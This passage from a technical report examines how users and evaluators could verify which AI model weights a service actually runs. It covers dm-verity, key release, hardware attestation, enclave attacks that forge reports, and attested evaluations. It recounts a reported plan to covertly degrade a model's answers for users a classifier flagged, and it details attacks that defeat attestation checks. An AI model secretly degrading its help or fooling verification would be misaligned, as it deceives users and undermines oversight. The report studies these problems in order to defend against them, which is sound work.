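| Kimi K2 | 554 GB | 13 minutes 25 seconds |

Heron's 8-bit copy would take a bit over a minute and a half at the speed of the two larger models, and Halden would need to do this only once per version. The extra 0.8% of storage is minor, and the main drawback is that servers load the model more slowly. With fast solid-state drives, reading all the files for the first time took about 80% longer with the checks, so a load that normally takes two minutes would take a little over three and a half. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity does no more checks and the model runs at full speed. Tinfoil plans to use improvements in a newer Linux kernel that make these first reads roughly 35% faster.

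Those overheads seem low for a service that keeps models loaded for days, but they would matter more to a company that constantly starts and stops servers to match demand.

For an open-weight model, anyone can download the files, run Modelwrap and compare the resulting root with the one in the attested configuration. Users can't do this for a model like Heron, whose weights are secret. They can tell whether the root has changed, but they need somebody with the files to confirm that it belongs to the tested version. If Halden gave Tarn the files, Tarn could compute the root and add it to the evaluation record.

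dm-verity guarantees what the serving software reads, but not what it does next. Some serving programs can round weights to fewer bits while loading them, or merge in an adapter. The settings that control this must also be in the measured configuration, or two servers could read identical files and end up running different models.

### Releasing the decryption key

A third approach is to encrypt the weights and give the key only to an approved enclave. Halden could then store Heron on the hosting company's disks without letting the company's staff read it. The exchange goes as follows:

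1. Halden encrypts Heron and leaves the key with a key broker, a service that decides who may have it.
2. An enclave on a rented server asks for the key, and the broker replies with a nonce.
3. The enclave sends back an attestation report containing the nonce, its measurements and a new public key. If Halden's policy requires it, evidence from the GPU comes too.
4. The broker checks the evidence and looks for the measurements on Halden's approved list.
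5. If they are there, it encrypts Heron's key with the enclave's public key. The enclave decrypts Heron inside protected memory.

NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a reference design of this kind. The model provider ships an encrypted model and a hardened virtual machine image, and the host can run the service but can't read the weights or the users' prompts. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* lists the platform provider and a "key-release authority" for the broker and its policy, so a developer in Halden's position may not control the broker alone.

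In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE published Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a proposed open standard for such arrangements. The manifest identifies a model's weights and lists the approved measurements. Both the model's builder and the custodian who runs the key broker sign it, and it can also link to an OpenSSF model signature. In *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), OPAQUE's Imran Siddique contrasts it with existing systems that protect customers: "WCM protects the model from the customer."

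The public demonstration tests the protocol's logic. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique runs it with an approved measurement and a changed one. The broker releases the key for the first and withholds it for the second. Both requests use synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key, and the program loads no weights. The 91 accompanying tests also rely on synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs. Pogorelec reports that OPAQUE separately ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public can't repeat those runs without suitable hardware.

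Permission under the standard expires, so the enclave must renew it regularly or stop serving and wipe the key. This is useful because if Tarn found a serious flaw in Heron after launch, Halden could refuse renewals, and servers it doesn't own should shut the model down. Siddique notes that a program's record of wiping the key doesn't prove that the key is gone from memory.

Key release mainly protects the weights' owner, though it also stops some substitutions. If the encryption detects tampering, a hosting administrator without the key can't produce a different model that decrypts correctly. But anybody at Halden who can encrypt models for the service could encrypt an untested checkpoint, and the broker would release its key to the same approved loader. A user who checked the server would see the usual measurement.

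If the loader is generic, the hosting administrator may also be able to direct it to their own broker, which would supply the key to weights of their choosing. Halden can prevent this by including the real broker's identity and the digest or root of the expected weights in the measured settings.

Anyone who can edit the broker's policy can also get the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a thief who takes over a cloud administrator's account, finds the encrypted weights and grants themselves access to the key with one small edit. Running the broker on the developer's own machine avoids that risk, but the developer then has to build a secure broker, which is difficult. Putting the broker inside an enclave keeps the key there permanently, though some kinds of enclave have no permanent storage. Wherever the broker runs, Halden should log every key it releases. Halden should also promptly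 remove old loader versions from the approved list, because an attacker could otherwise start one with a known flaw, pass the broker's checks to get Heron's key and use the flaw to steal the weights.

Halden can combine key release with one of the other methods. Tinfoil, for instance, can encrypt a private model's disk, release the key only to an attested enclave, and still check every read against the root. Red Hat, which is working with the Tinfoil project, calls for mutual attestation, in which the model's owner checks the enclave before releasing the key and the user checks it before sending data.

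The three methods give different evidence to different people. The auditor in this table is someone like Tarn who has the tested files.

| Method | User | Auditor | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash at loading | The digest of the weights that the server loaded | Whether that digest matches the tested files | Whether a rented server loaded the right version |
| Check on every read | That the server can read only weights with a particular root | Whether the tested files produce that root | That the host can't alter the weights on disk without causing errors |
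| Key release alone | Almost nothing about which weights are running | Which software could obtain the key, if the auditor can see the policy and logs | That only approved software can decrypt the weights |

All of this assumes that the hardware protects its secrets and that the approved software does what its reviewers think it does. Siddique gives an example of the second assumption failing. If someone approves a serving program that has a function for exporting weights, attestation will still confirm that the approved program is running.

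### The same weights, a different service

Even when a server has loaded the evaluated weights, its operator can change the model's answers in other ways, and Anthropic gave an unusually clear example of this in June 2026. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* recounts that the system card for Claude Fable, published on 9 June, described a classifier that looked for people using the model to develop frontier language models, which the terms of service prohibited. If the classifier detected such use, the system would make Fable's answers worse without telling the user. The card said it might do this by, for example, changing the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction), or using a small amount of fine-tuning of the kind that produces an adapter.

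None of the three requires changing the base weights. A user with perfect proof that the server had loaded Fable's tested weights could still have received deliberately degraded answers. After public criticism, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with the visible switch to Claude Opus 4.8.

Forethought, a research organisation, argues that the original plan conflicted with Claude's constitution, under which Claude should say so when it isn't fully helping. It worries more broadly that a company could apply such changes to a tiny share of users, or withdraw them within hours, and outsiders would struggle to notice. A government could also press a company to alter answers on certain subjects. Forethought wants companies to promise not to use hidden interventions, and to publish "system specs" that cover the complete service as well as the model. It calls such pledges rather weak protection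 and expects outside verification to replace them eventually.

Anthropic did disclose the mechanism in its system card, and that is how people came to object to it. An evaluator who relied on attestation alone would have needed measurements of much more than the weights. For Heron, Halden would have to measure the following:

| Part of the service | How it can change the answers | What to measure |
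|---|---|---|
| System prompt and chat template | Adds instructions that the user can't see | The text, and the code that chooses between versions |
| Adapters and steering vectors | Change behaviour while the base files stay the same | Each file, and the rule for when to apply it |
| Classifiers | Block requests or trigger different treatment | Their weights and thresholds, and what happens after a detection |
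| Router and fallback models | Send some requests to another model | The list of permitted servers and models, and the rule for choosing |
| Serving software and settings | Affect sampling, length of reasoning and numerical accuracy | The program's digest and its configuration file |

The rules in the right-hand column matter because a server can treat a request differently depending on the user or the subject. Halden can't publish a new measurement for every request, but it can measure the program that decides how to treat each one. An auditor who reads that program can then check whether it has a rule that weakens Heron's answers for certain people.

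*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* shows that some of this is practical. Besides its main model, the system runs one model that detects leaks of private information and another that rewrites answers containing them. The enclave signs a separate statement for each. A verifier can therefore see that the answer passed through the expected leak-detection model, and whether the rewriting model changed it.

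Encrypting requests directly to the enclave also helps, because a program elsewhere in Halden's network then can't insert extra instructions or read the request to decide how to treat it. Anything that modifies the prompt has to run inside the enclave, where the processor measures it, or on the user's own device before encryption. This protection is lost if an ordinary web server decrypts the request before it reaches the enclave.

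Routing makes verification harder because the user's software may never contact the model's server directly. Tinfoil runs its router in an enclave too, so the user's software checks the router, and the router checks each model server. A fixed list in the router's program links each model name to a public repository of approved releases, and changing the list changes the router's measurement. Tinfoil's ordinary backend can send the router a list of servers, but it can't assign a model name to a different repository.

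According to Tinfoil's documentation, the router accepts the latest release in that repository. If Tinfoil published a release with different weights under the same name, the router would start sending requests to it. The transparency log would record the change, so Tinfoil couldn't hide it, but a user who needed a particular version would have to look up the release and compare it. Users can do this because Tinfoil publishes each release and includes in every response the name of the server that produced it.

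Measuring the complete configuration is a problem for companies with secret safety filters, because publishing a classifier's rules could help people get around it. Halden could publish only the digests and let Tarn inspect the rules in confidence. If each part had a separate digest, as in the evaluation record, the public would know that a filter had changed, and Tarn could say whether the change mattered.

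### What the public can verify today

As of late 2026, no developer of a leading closed model appears to let ordinary API customers verify which weights produce the responses they receive. The services that come closest run open-weight models or focus on keeping users' data private.

Anthropic's main publication on the subject is a 2025 paper with Pattern Labs. It presents a reference design for confidential inference, in which the hosting company can read neither the users' data nor the model. The paper covers the enclave, the encryption of the model and the process for building the software, and lists ways to attack each. It doesn't describe a working Claude service. The design is meant to provide confidentiality. The paper treats letting users confirm that they are talking to the genuine inference system as desirable but optional, and it doesn't propose publishing a digest of the weights.

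Tinfoil's service is the clearest case in which outsiders can check the loaded weights. Tinfoil says it has seen no other provider offer this guarantee, but it is describing its own product. Phala's *Confidential AI Models* also advertises attestation reports and signed receipts for open-weight families such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi.

Phala's catalogue page *Claude Opus 4.8* lists Anthropic's model with Phala as the provider and "Intel TDX" as the type of attestation, but it doesn't mention any measurement of Claude's weights. If the attested machine is a gateway that forwards requests to Anthropic, the attestation report covers only the gateway's software, not what Anthropic runs.

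Cohere lets customers verify more than most model developers do. Customers of its encrypted service can check the firmware, kernel, serving software and container policy, and they get an attestation certificate with every response. But Cohere doesn't list the weights among the components that the hardware measures. One of the measured components might indirectly determine which weights are loaded, as Tinfoil's configuration file does, but customers would have to check the source code to find out.

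The largest technology companies have built private AI services mainly to protect personal data. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of its AI features would run on Google's servers with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple will publish all the programs for inspection and keep a ledger of the hardware that nobody can rewrite without detection. Attestation of components that could leak users' data relies on at least two independent manufacturers. The announcement doesn't mention verifying the model's weights, but Apple planned to publish more technical detail later in the year.

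Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on the company's TPU chips. At its launch in November 2025, Google cited an external audit and said it planned further attestation for outsiders. The auditor, NCC Group (2025), noted that the system's reliance on proprietary hardware makes the audit difficult for others to repeat. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* covers attested connections and a transparency process for released artifacts. At the end of 2025, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* judged that users couldn't fully verify any of these services, partly because neither Apple nor Meta had made all its software reproducible. It also quoted OpenAI's long-term plan to encrypt ChatGPT messages on users' devices, and gave a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch private AI clouds by mid-2027.

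A lack of suitable hardware is becoming a weaker reason not to prove which weights a server has loaded. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) reports that Google Cloud now rents out confidential machines with NVIDIA GPUs, offers Intel's service as an independent verifier, and has released free software for encrypting prompts to an attested server. Halden could build most of what it needs for Heron from these parts.

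Attestation takes more work when a company serves one model on several makes of chip. Anthropic runs Claude on three, and each would need its own attestation and possibly its own converted copy of the weights. But once a developer has attested servers, publishing the root for each copy takes little extra work. It wouldn't reveal the weights, and it would let users notice an unannounced change of model.

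## What hardware attestation depends on

A valid attestation report on a Heron server is only as good as the people and equipment behind it. Tarn, the outside evaluator, would have to trust five things before relying on one:

| What Tarn has to trust | Who controls it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's secret key and firmware | AMD, Intel or NVIDIA | Someone steals the key, or a flaw in the firmware lets an attacker fake a report |
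| The physical security of the machine | Whoever runs the data centre | Someone tampers with the hardware |
| The code inside the enclave | Halden | The approved program has a bug or a back door |
| The reference values | Whoever publishes them | The expected measurement belongs to a dishonest program |
| The certificate and revocation service | The chip maker, or a company that checks reports for users | A machine with a known flaw or a stolen key still passes |

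Chip makers' firmware has had serious flaws. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD's processors used an insecure hash function to check signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions that control the chip. A machine running SEV-SNP could therefore load malicious microcode. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, argues that the keys are also a concern because Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root key material for every processor they ship, and a government could order them to hand it over. The engineer admits that this is speculative.

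Prem, which sells encrypted AI inference, warns customers that a valid manufacturer's signature shows only that the evidence came from genuine hardware. Prem's software also compares the measurements in that evidence with a signed list of approved releases. Anyone who can add a program to such a list can get that program accepted.

### Physical attacks on enclaves

The processor keeps an enclave's data in ordinary memory modules, which anyone who opens the server can reach, so it encrypts everything it stores there. To cover a server's very large memory, AMD and Intel use a fairly simple form of encryption. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the processor can confirm that memory is encrypted but not that it is current, so old data still decrypts correctly. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) identifies a second weakness in that identical data at the same address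 always looks identical once encrypted under the same key.

Researchers published at least five physical attacks on server enclaves between December 2024 and September 2026. Most use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. Several of the attacks affect SGX, an older Intel design whose enclaves protect a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

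BadRAM needs only brief access to a memory module. On Intel machines it exposed patterns of memory access but not the data itself, according to heise's *BadRAM*. The effect was much worse on AMD machines, where the attack forges attestation reports, "undermining all trust in SEV-SNP", according to the doctoral thesis of Wilke, one of the researchers. AMD responded by adding a check at start-up. Within a year some of the same researchers had built Battering RAM, which SecurityWeek reports can get past both companies' newer defences.

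WireTap and TEE.fail are more worrying for attestation because they extracted the keys that Intel machines use to sign reports. The TEE.fail researchers signed a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed at Intel's highest trust level. They could also run AI workloads outside any enclave while NVIDIA's checks still succeeded. They told The Hacker News (2025) that they could return incorrect output "while still faking a successfully completed attestation process".

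A stolen key is worse than a compromised server because it works anywhere. Halden wouldn't have to touch the machines that serve Heron. It could buy one server, extract its key in a laboratory, and sign reports with Heron's approved measurement and a fresh nonce as long as nobody revoked the key. Tarn couldn't distinguish these reports from genuine ones by their signatures.

DDRop, the most recent of the five, forges reports without stealing a key. De Meulemeester and colleagues started a rogue virtual machine on an Intel server and replaced the virtual machine's recorded measurement with that of a legitimate one. The processor then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. Intel's optional, stronger memory protection didn't prevent this. DDRop's interposer runs at full speed and takes minutes to install, whereas earlier interposers for current memory were bulky and slowed the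 server down.

The costs below cover parts but not the researchers' time. The BadRAM figure comes from SecurityWeek. DDR4 and DDR5 are the previous and current generations of server memory.

| Attack | Platform | Access and rough cost | Result | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, December 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | Brief access to a memory module; $10 | False reports | AMD rated it medium severity and added a check |
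| Battering RAM, autumn 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Interposer; $50 | Exposed data and altered protected memory | Both companies call it out of scope |
| WireTap, autumn 2025 | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Interposer for up to 45 minutes; under $1,000 | Stolen signing key, so false reports | Intel calls it out of scope |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Interposer for about 15 minutes; $1,000 | Exposed data on both makes; false reports for Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs | Both companies call it out of scope |
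| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | One brief visit to install an interposer; $159 | Exposed data and false reports on Intel TDX; interference with AMD virtual machines | The researchers told Intel and AMD before publishing |

"Out of scope" means the companies never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the new research doesn't change its position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a fix. Neither company could easily provide one anyway because, as Sakurai explains, it would require redesigning the processor's encryption hardware. Servers already in use will therefore stay vulnerable until their owners replace them. An earlier consumer version of SGX resisted this kind of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow.

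A $10 attack had forged AMD's attestation reports by the end of 2024, but *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a security guide from the research organisation RAND, repeats a vendor's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access".

### Attacks through firmware

Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, in *FABRICKED*, forged AMD attestation reports with software alone. They assumed an attacker who controls the hypervisor, which manages the virtual machines, and the motherboard's start-up firmware. AMD tells customers that they need not trust either of these, so the attack is one that AMD claims to protect against.

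AMD fixed that flaw, but a related team at ETH Zurich found another. XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents an attack that can forge valid attestation reports and read or change a protected virtual machine's memory. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that reading and changing memory worked in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, a malicious virtual machine produced attestation reports that described a harmless one. The attack requires a device such as a graphics card in the server, which most AI servers have. The team tested one current AMD processor and thinks the two previous generations may be affected.

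Researchers disclosed Skyfall in the same week. It leaks data from AMD machines but doesn't forge attestation reports. The researchers used it to recover a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine. If Halden relied on key release to protect Heron, a similar leak could give a hosting administrator the weights.

Software attacks have hit Intel's enclaves too. Unmitigated Risk lists Downfall, which affected SGX in 2023, and TDXdown and Heckler, which affected TDX in 2024. Nobody outside Intel can easily tell whether its processors also have a flaw like the one described in *FABRICKED*. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to look for one but gave up because Intel's checking mechanism is proprietary and undocumented.

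### When the developer owns the machine

Chip makers designed confidential computing for customers who run their own software on somebody else's computers. A hospital that rents a cloud server, for example, chose the software and has no reason to cheat itself. It worries about the cloud company's administrators and other customers, most of whom never get near the hardware. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) notes that threat models in this field have always excluded physical attacks. That is reasonable for the hospital, because large cloud companies have armed guards and biometric locks, and they would lose a lot of business if an employee revealed that the company had stolen a customer's data.

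Heron's users instead want proof about Halden, which wrote the software and owns the buildings that house many of its servers. Halden hires the guards and can take a server out of the rack for a month.

NVIDIA's own threat model shows how much this changes. Its reference design won't protect against:

- a malicious virtual machine image from the model provider;
- vulnerable inference code inside the enclave;
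- an application that logs what users send;
- a compromised administrator of attestation or key release;
- side channels, which leak secrets through such things as timing;
- physical attack.

For the hospital, these are leftover risks, most of which would need a supplier to turn dishonest or get hacked, but someone who doubts Halden would see them as ways Halden could cheat. To limit the damage any one party can do, NVIDIA divides the work between a model provider, a platform operator, an application developer and a key-release authority. When Halden serves Heron from its own data centre, it can fill all four roles, so the division no longer protects anybody from Halden.

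Research on AI attestation often relies on the chip makers' assumptions. *PAL*M* (2026) proposes a way to attest properties of large generative models on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, which is close to what Heron's users need. Its threat model covers an attacker who controls the host machine but excludes interposers and physically swapped GPUs. Its guarantees are therefore useful against a hosting company's remote administrator, but much less useful against a developer who can physically tamper with the hardware.

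Forgery is still unlikely, because a false report would require several Halden employees to keep a secret, and discovery would be disastrous for the company. Halden could also cheat more simply by writing a deceptive serving program, publishing its measurement as the approved one, and having sound hardware attest it.

### From a measurement to a known program

Publishing the source code doesn't prevent that trick if nobody can connect the code to the measurement. Halden could publish an honest program and run another. Tarn needs a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same bytes. It can then do the following:

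1. Read the source code and check what the program does with weights, prompts and answers.
2. Compile the code on its own computer, with the tools and settings that Halden specifies.
3. Calculate the measurement that the resulting image should produce.
4. Compare it with the measurement in the server's report.

If they match, Tarn knows the server started the program it has just read. Ordinary builds often fail this test for trivial reasons, such as a compiler writing the time of day into its output or processing files in whatever order the disk returns them.

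Large cloud companies haven't made their own layers of software reproducible. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google publishes the firmware that starts its confidential virtual machines and signs the measurements, but it hasn't released the source, and its private build tools prevent an independent rebuild. Microsoft has published the source of the layer that runs beneath customers' virtual machines on Azure, but not a way to reproduce the build. A customer can confirm that each company is running the software it intended to run, but can't find out exactly what that software is. If Halden rents such machines, a reproducible build of its own serving software won't show what the cloud company is running beneath it.

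The measurement also has to cover all the code that can run. The same post describes tables of hardware information that the host passes to a virtual machine at start-up. These tables can contain small programs, which the operating system runs with access to protected memory. Google's cloud did not measure the tables, so a host could in principle alter the machine's behaviour without changing the measurement.

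NVIDIA suggests that high-assurance deployments may need source review, outside audits or evidence of reproducible builds. If the user doubts the developer, at least one outsider has to do this work. The main drawbacks are the engineering time and some loss of secrecy. Halden could show the code in confidence to Tarn and two or three other auditors, and have each publish the measurement it calculated. An auditor can still miss a well-hidden back door.

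### Moving the machines out of the developer's hands

Halden could deal with the risk of physical tampering by serving Heron only from a hosting company's machines. The company's guards would keep Halden away from the hardware, and the enclave would prevent the company from accessing the weights. Halden would then need the company's help to tamper with a server, and the company would gain little by helping.

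This arrangement restores much of the separation chip makers intended, but it is expensive for a developer that has already built its own data centres, because it can't use them for attested service. The host also has to be independent. A company that owns shares in Halden, or gets most of its revenue from it, would be a poor choice. A government with power over both Halden and the host could also compel them to cooperate.

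Hosting alone doesn't help if Halden can answer users from a machine somewhere else. An ordinary attestation report identifies the software but not where the machine is. The Ritual engineer could start Google's published firmware in a basement laboratory and get an Intel report that looked exactly like one from Google's cloud. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes the same gap in NVIDIA's GPU reports.

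Attackers may be able to exploit this gap in existing services. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, showing that an attacker could silently divert an encrypted connection carrying attestation evidence from a legitimate server to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented a relay attack. The affected systems include Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp. Sakurai argues that proving the machine is in a guarded building would deal with both problems, because well-designed connections fail only if a private key leaks and, barring software flaws, leaking a key takes a physical attack.

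### Proof of location

Most schemes that offer such proof rely on a unique identifier in each processor. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, an organisation reads the identifier from every machine it guards and signs a certificate for each one. Tarn's software would check the chip's report as usual, then confirm that the identifier in the report matches one in the organisation's certificates. A key stolen from a server in Halden's laboratory would fail this check because it would carry that server's identifier, which matches none of the certificates.

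| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Processors | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD | AMD | Apparently closed to other organisations |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel | Users have to trust the owner |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | A cloud company, through a separate security module | Varies with the design | 300–550 milliseconds for the module's report, and another component to trust |
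| Proof of Cloud | An alliance of independent organisations | Varies with the evidence | Visits by witnesses, and a majority vote to add a machine |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and Arm | Users have to trust the organisation's physical security |

TEE Anchor added only about 5 milliseconds to each check in Sakurai's tests, so speed is no obstacle. It is harder to decide who should sign the certificate for each server. A certificate from Halden for its own servers would prove that Halden has them, which is what worries the user. The hosting company can sign for rented servers. Something closer to Proof of Cloud would be better for servers in Halden's buildings, with outsiders who visit, record the processors and seal the machines.

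Visits are costly, and they show only where a processor was that day. Somebody could open the server the following week. Proof of Cloud's specification includes continuous monitoring, but the alliance had only reached the stage of using human witnesses when the Ritual engineer assessed it. A developer with many thousands of servers could more realistically set aside a small, closely watched group of machines for attested requests.

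### Two makes of chip

Another option is to run Heron on both an AMD server and an Intel server and compare the answers. A flaw in one company's firmware, such as the one behind Mior, would no longer be enough to fool a user. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that running a program with several operators makes its output more trustworthy, because one honest operator is enough to expose a difference. However, each extra operator makes it harder to keep the weights and the user's data secret, because they could leak from any of them.

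The comparison requires a second run, which roughly doubles the computation for each answer. It also causes false alarms, because honest servers with different hardware can round numbers differently and output different words. Apple's plan to require attestation from at least two independent manufacturers for some components avoids the second run, though Apple designed it to protect users' privacy.

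Using two makes of processor adds little if both are in Halden's building. TEE.fail and DDRop each affect Intel and AMD machines, and both servers might use the same NVIDIA GPUs. Halden would get more for the extra money by placing the two servers with different hosting companies.

### Revocation and minimum firmware versions

Firmware flaws are the easiest of these problems to repair. A report identifies the version of the machine's security firmware, and the processor gets a new signing key with each security update. Tarn's software can therefore set a minimum version and reject reports from older versions. This restores trust in machines that have the fix, if everyone installs it quickly.

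The Mior fix shows how slow this can be. AMD's security firmware for it is dated 12 August 2026, and the attack became public in mid-November. AMD planned to give server makers the necessary platform firmware in December, and the server makers then have to pass it on to their customers. Tarn might have rejected nearly every honest AMD server if it had raised its minimum version on the day of disclosure, but if it waits, it will accept reports that an attacker could have forged.

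Requiring a minimum version doesn't help against interposers. WireTap and TEE.fail extracted keys from fully updated machines that Intel's checks rated as trustworthy. A stolen key can be revoked, but only after someone learns of the theft, and a developer that extracted a key from its own server won't report it.

Sakurai notes that after a theft is discovered, chip makers may take time to process a revocation, but the organisation that vouched for a machine can withdraw its certificate immediately. Looking up withdrawn certificates added less than a millisecond to each check. Intel's ownership scheme has a further safeguard, because a factory reset gives the machine a new identifier and reports under the old one no longer match any current endorsement.

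Revocation also casts doubt on reports that Tarn has already accepted. If Tarn learns in March that somebody extracted a server's key the previous autumn, every report signed with that key since then is suspect. Tarn should keep each report it accepts, with the date, the processor's identifier and the firmware version, so that it can work out which conclusions to withdraw.

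## Running the evaluation inside attested hardware

When Tarn tested Heron through the private API, it had to rely on Halden's word about which weights were in use. Running the test inside an enclave removes this weakness. Halden supplies the weights, and Tarn supplies its test code and harmful requests. Software that both have checked then hashes everything, runs the test and has the hardware sign a report.

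The attestation report binds the digests of the model, the test code and the test data to the score. If a server later produces one with the same model digest, its users know that the score belongs to the weights it is running. This doesn't require Halden to give Tarn the weights or Tarn to show Halden its requests.

### The three protocols of Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for the whole process, from converting the weights to handling the user's prompt. It uses three protocols, each in its own enclave. Each enclave first publishes an attestation report containing a new public key, and everyone checks the report before encrypting anything with that key.

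The first protocol is optional and makes a quantised copy:

1. Halden encrypts the 16-bit Heron and uploads it.
2. The enclave decrypts the weights, converts them to fewer bits and hashes both versions.
3. It sends the converted copy back to Halden in encrypted form, and publishes a signed report with both digests in a transparency log.

The enclave computes both digests itself, so nobody has to trust the engineer who runs the conversion. If the engineer uploaded the wrong checkpoint, the report would contain that checkpoint's digest instead of the one from step 48,200.

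The second protocol runs the test:

1. Halden uploads the encrypted copy, and Tarn uploads its encrypted code and data.
2. The enclave runs Tarn's code on the model in a sandbox, so that malicious code from either side can't interfere with the hashing or the report.
3. Tarn's code produces a single overall result.
4. The enclave publishes the result in the log, along with a signed report on the model and the test, and shuts down.

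For the last step, the paper's text describes a report that covers the result, but its pseudocode passes only the digests of the model and the test to the signing function. An implementation that followed the pseudocode exactly would leave the score unsigned, so someone could attach a better score to a genuine report. Schnabl and colleagues also leave out protection against replayed messages, which a real system would need.

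The third protocol serves users:

1. A new enclave downloads the earlier reports from the log and includes them in its own attestation report.
2. Halden uploads the encrypted model. The enclave hashes it and shuts down if the digest doesn't match.
3. The user checks the enclave's report and sends an encrypted prompt.
4. The enclave returns the answer with a signed report that links the model's digest, the prompt, the answer and the test result.

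If Heron gave a dangerous answer after passing its test, the user could take that last report to a regulator, and Halden couldn't plausibly claim that the answer came from some other model.

The design allows Halden to test the quantised copy and serve the full-precision original, since the first report links the two. This is the design's weakest point, because the link doesn't rule out the quantisation attack that Egashira and colleagues described. A cautious user would accept only the digest of the copy that Tarn tested.

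A test is easier to protect from physical tampering than a public service. Tarn needs one machine for a few days, so it could insist on a host that Halden doesn't control. Halden would then risk exposing Heron's weights, because the host could physically attack the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on chips from several manufacturers so that readers can choose which one to trust, but they note that a single broken enclave would be enough to leak the model and the test data.

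### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, quantised to 4 bits to save memory, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering exam questions, summaries and toxic chat messages. For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model on ordinary processors and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
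|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct exam answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The paper's headline figures put the cost of the enclave at 2.2 times that of ordinary CPU inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference. The first figure matches the table, but the second is the ratio between the ordinary four-core processor and the GPU. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

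If Tarn sent its 1,200 requests to this prototype and each answer were 300 tokens long, the test would take 54 hours, compared with half an hour on the GPU, even though the prototype's model is about a ninth the size of Heron. Time is a bigger problem than the bill, which would be only about $21.

Most of the delay came from the lack of a GPU. The enclave itself was only 10% slower than an ordinary machine with the same number of cores, though it cost twice as much, mainly because it needed a larger rented machine. Schnabl and colleagues guessed that using confidential GPUs might reduce the overhead to about five times. In 2025 they wrote that such GPUs couldn't yet work together in one enclave, but by 2026 engineers were measuring machines with eight.

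### The running cost of confidential GPUs

Recent measurements are much better than that guess, though they vary a lot. A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), cites an overhead of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion. Two teams have since published detailed tests on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips: *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Asad and Grunseid (2026), and *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, by Verma and Drean (2026), two engineers at Tinfoil. Both teams work for companies that sell confidential computing, but they also report unfavorable results.

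| Workload | Asad and Grunseid | Verma and Drean |
|---|---|---|
| Inference with adapted software | Under 1% on one GPU, about 3% on eight | As low as 1% |
| Inference with standard software | 30–40% | About 30% on a busy machine, over 100% on a quiet one |
| Training or fine-tuning | 10–13% | 18–32% |

The software makes such a difference because confidential mode slows the GPU's communication with the main processor, while the GPU's calculations still run at full speed. The GPU can't read the enclave's memory directly, so data has to pass through an encrypted staging area. Commands also take longer to issue. On one of the GPUs that Verma and Drean tested, the time per command rose from 7.4 to 26 microseconds, and generating a token can take hundreds of commands.

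Serving software can avoid most of this slowdown by recording the sequence of commands once, in what NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph, and replaying it with a single instruction. Asad and Grunseid measured the effect with an artificial workload that needed about 181 commands per step. When the processor sent the commands one at a time, confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long. With a recorded graph, confidential mode made each step take only 4% longer.

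A second delay occurs after each token, when the GPU copies the selected token to the scheduler, the program that schedules its work. Normally the scheduler prepares the next step while the copy runs. In confidential mode it may have to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. Software that NVIDIA has adapted moves this wait to a separate thread.

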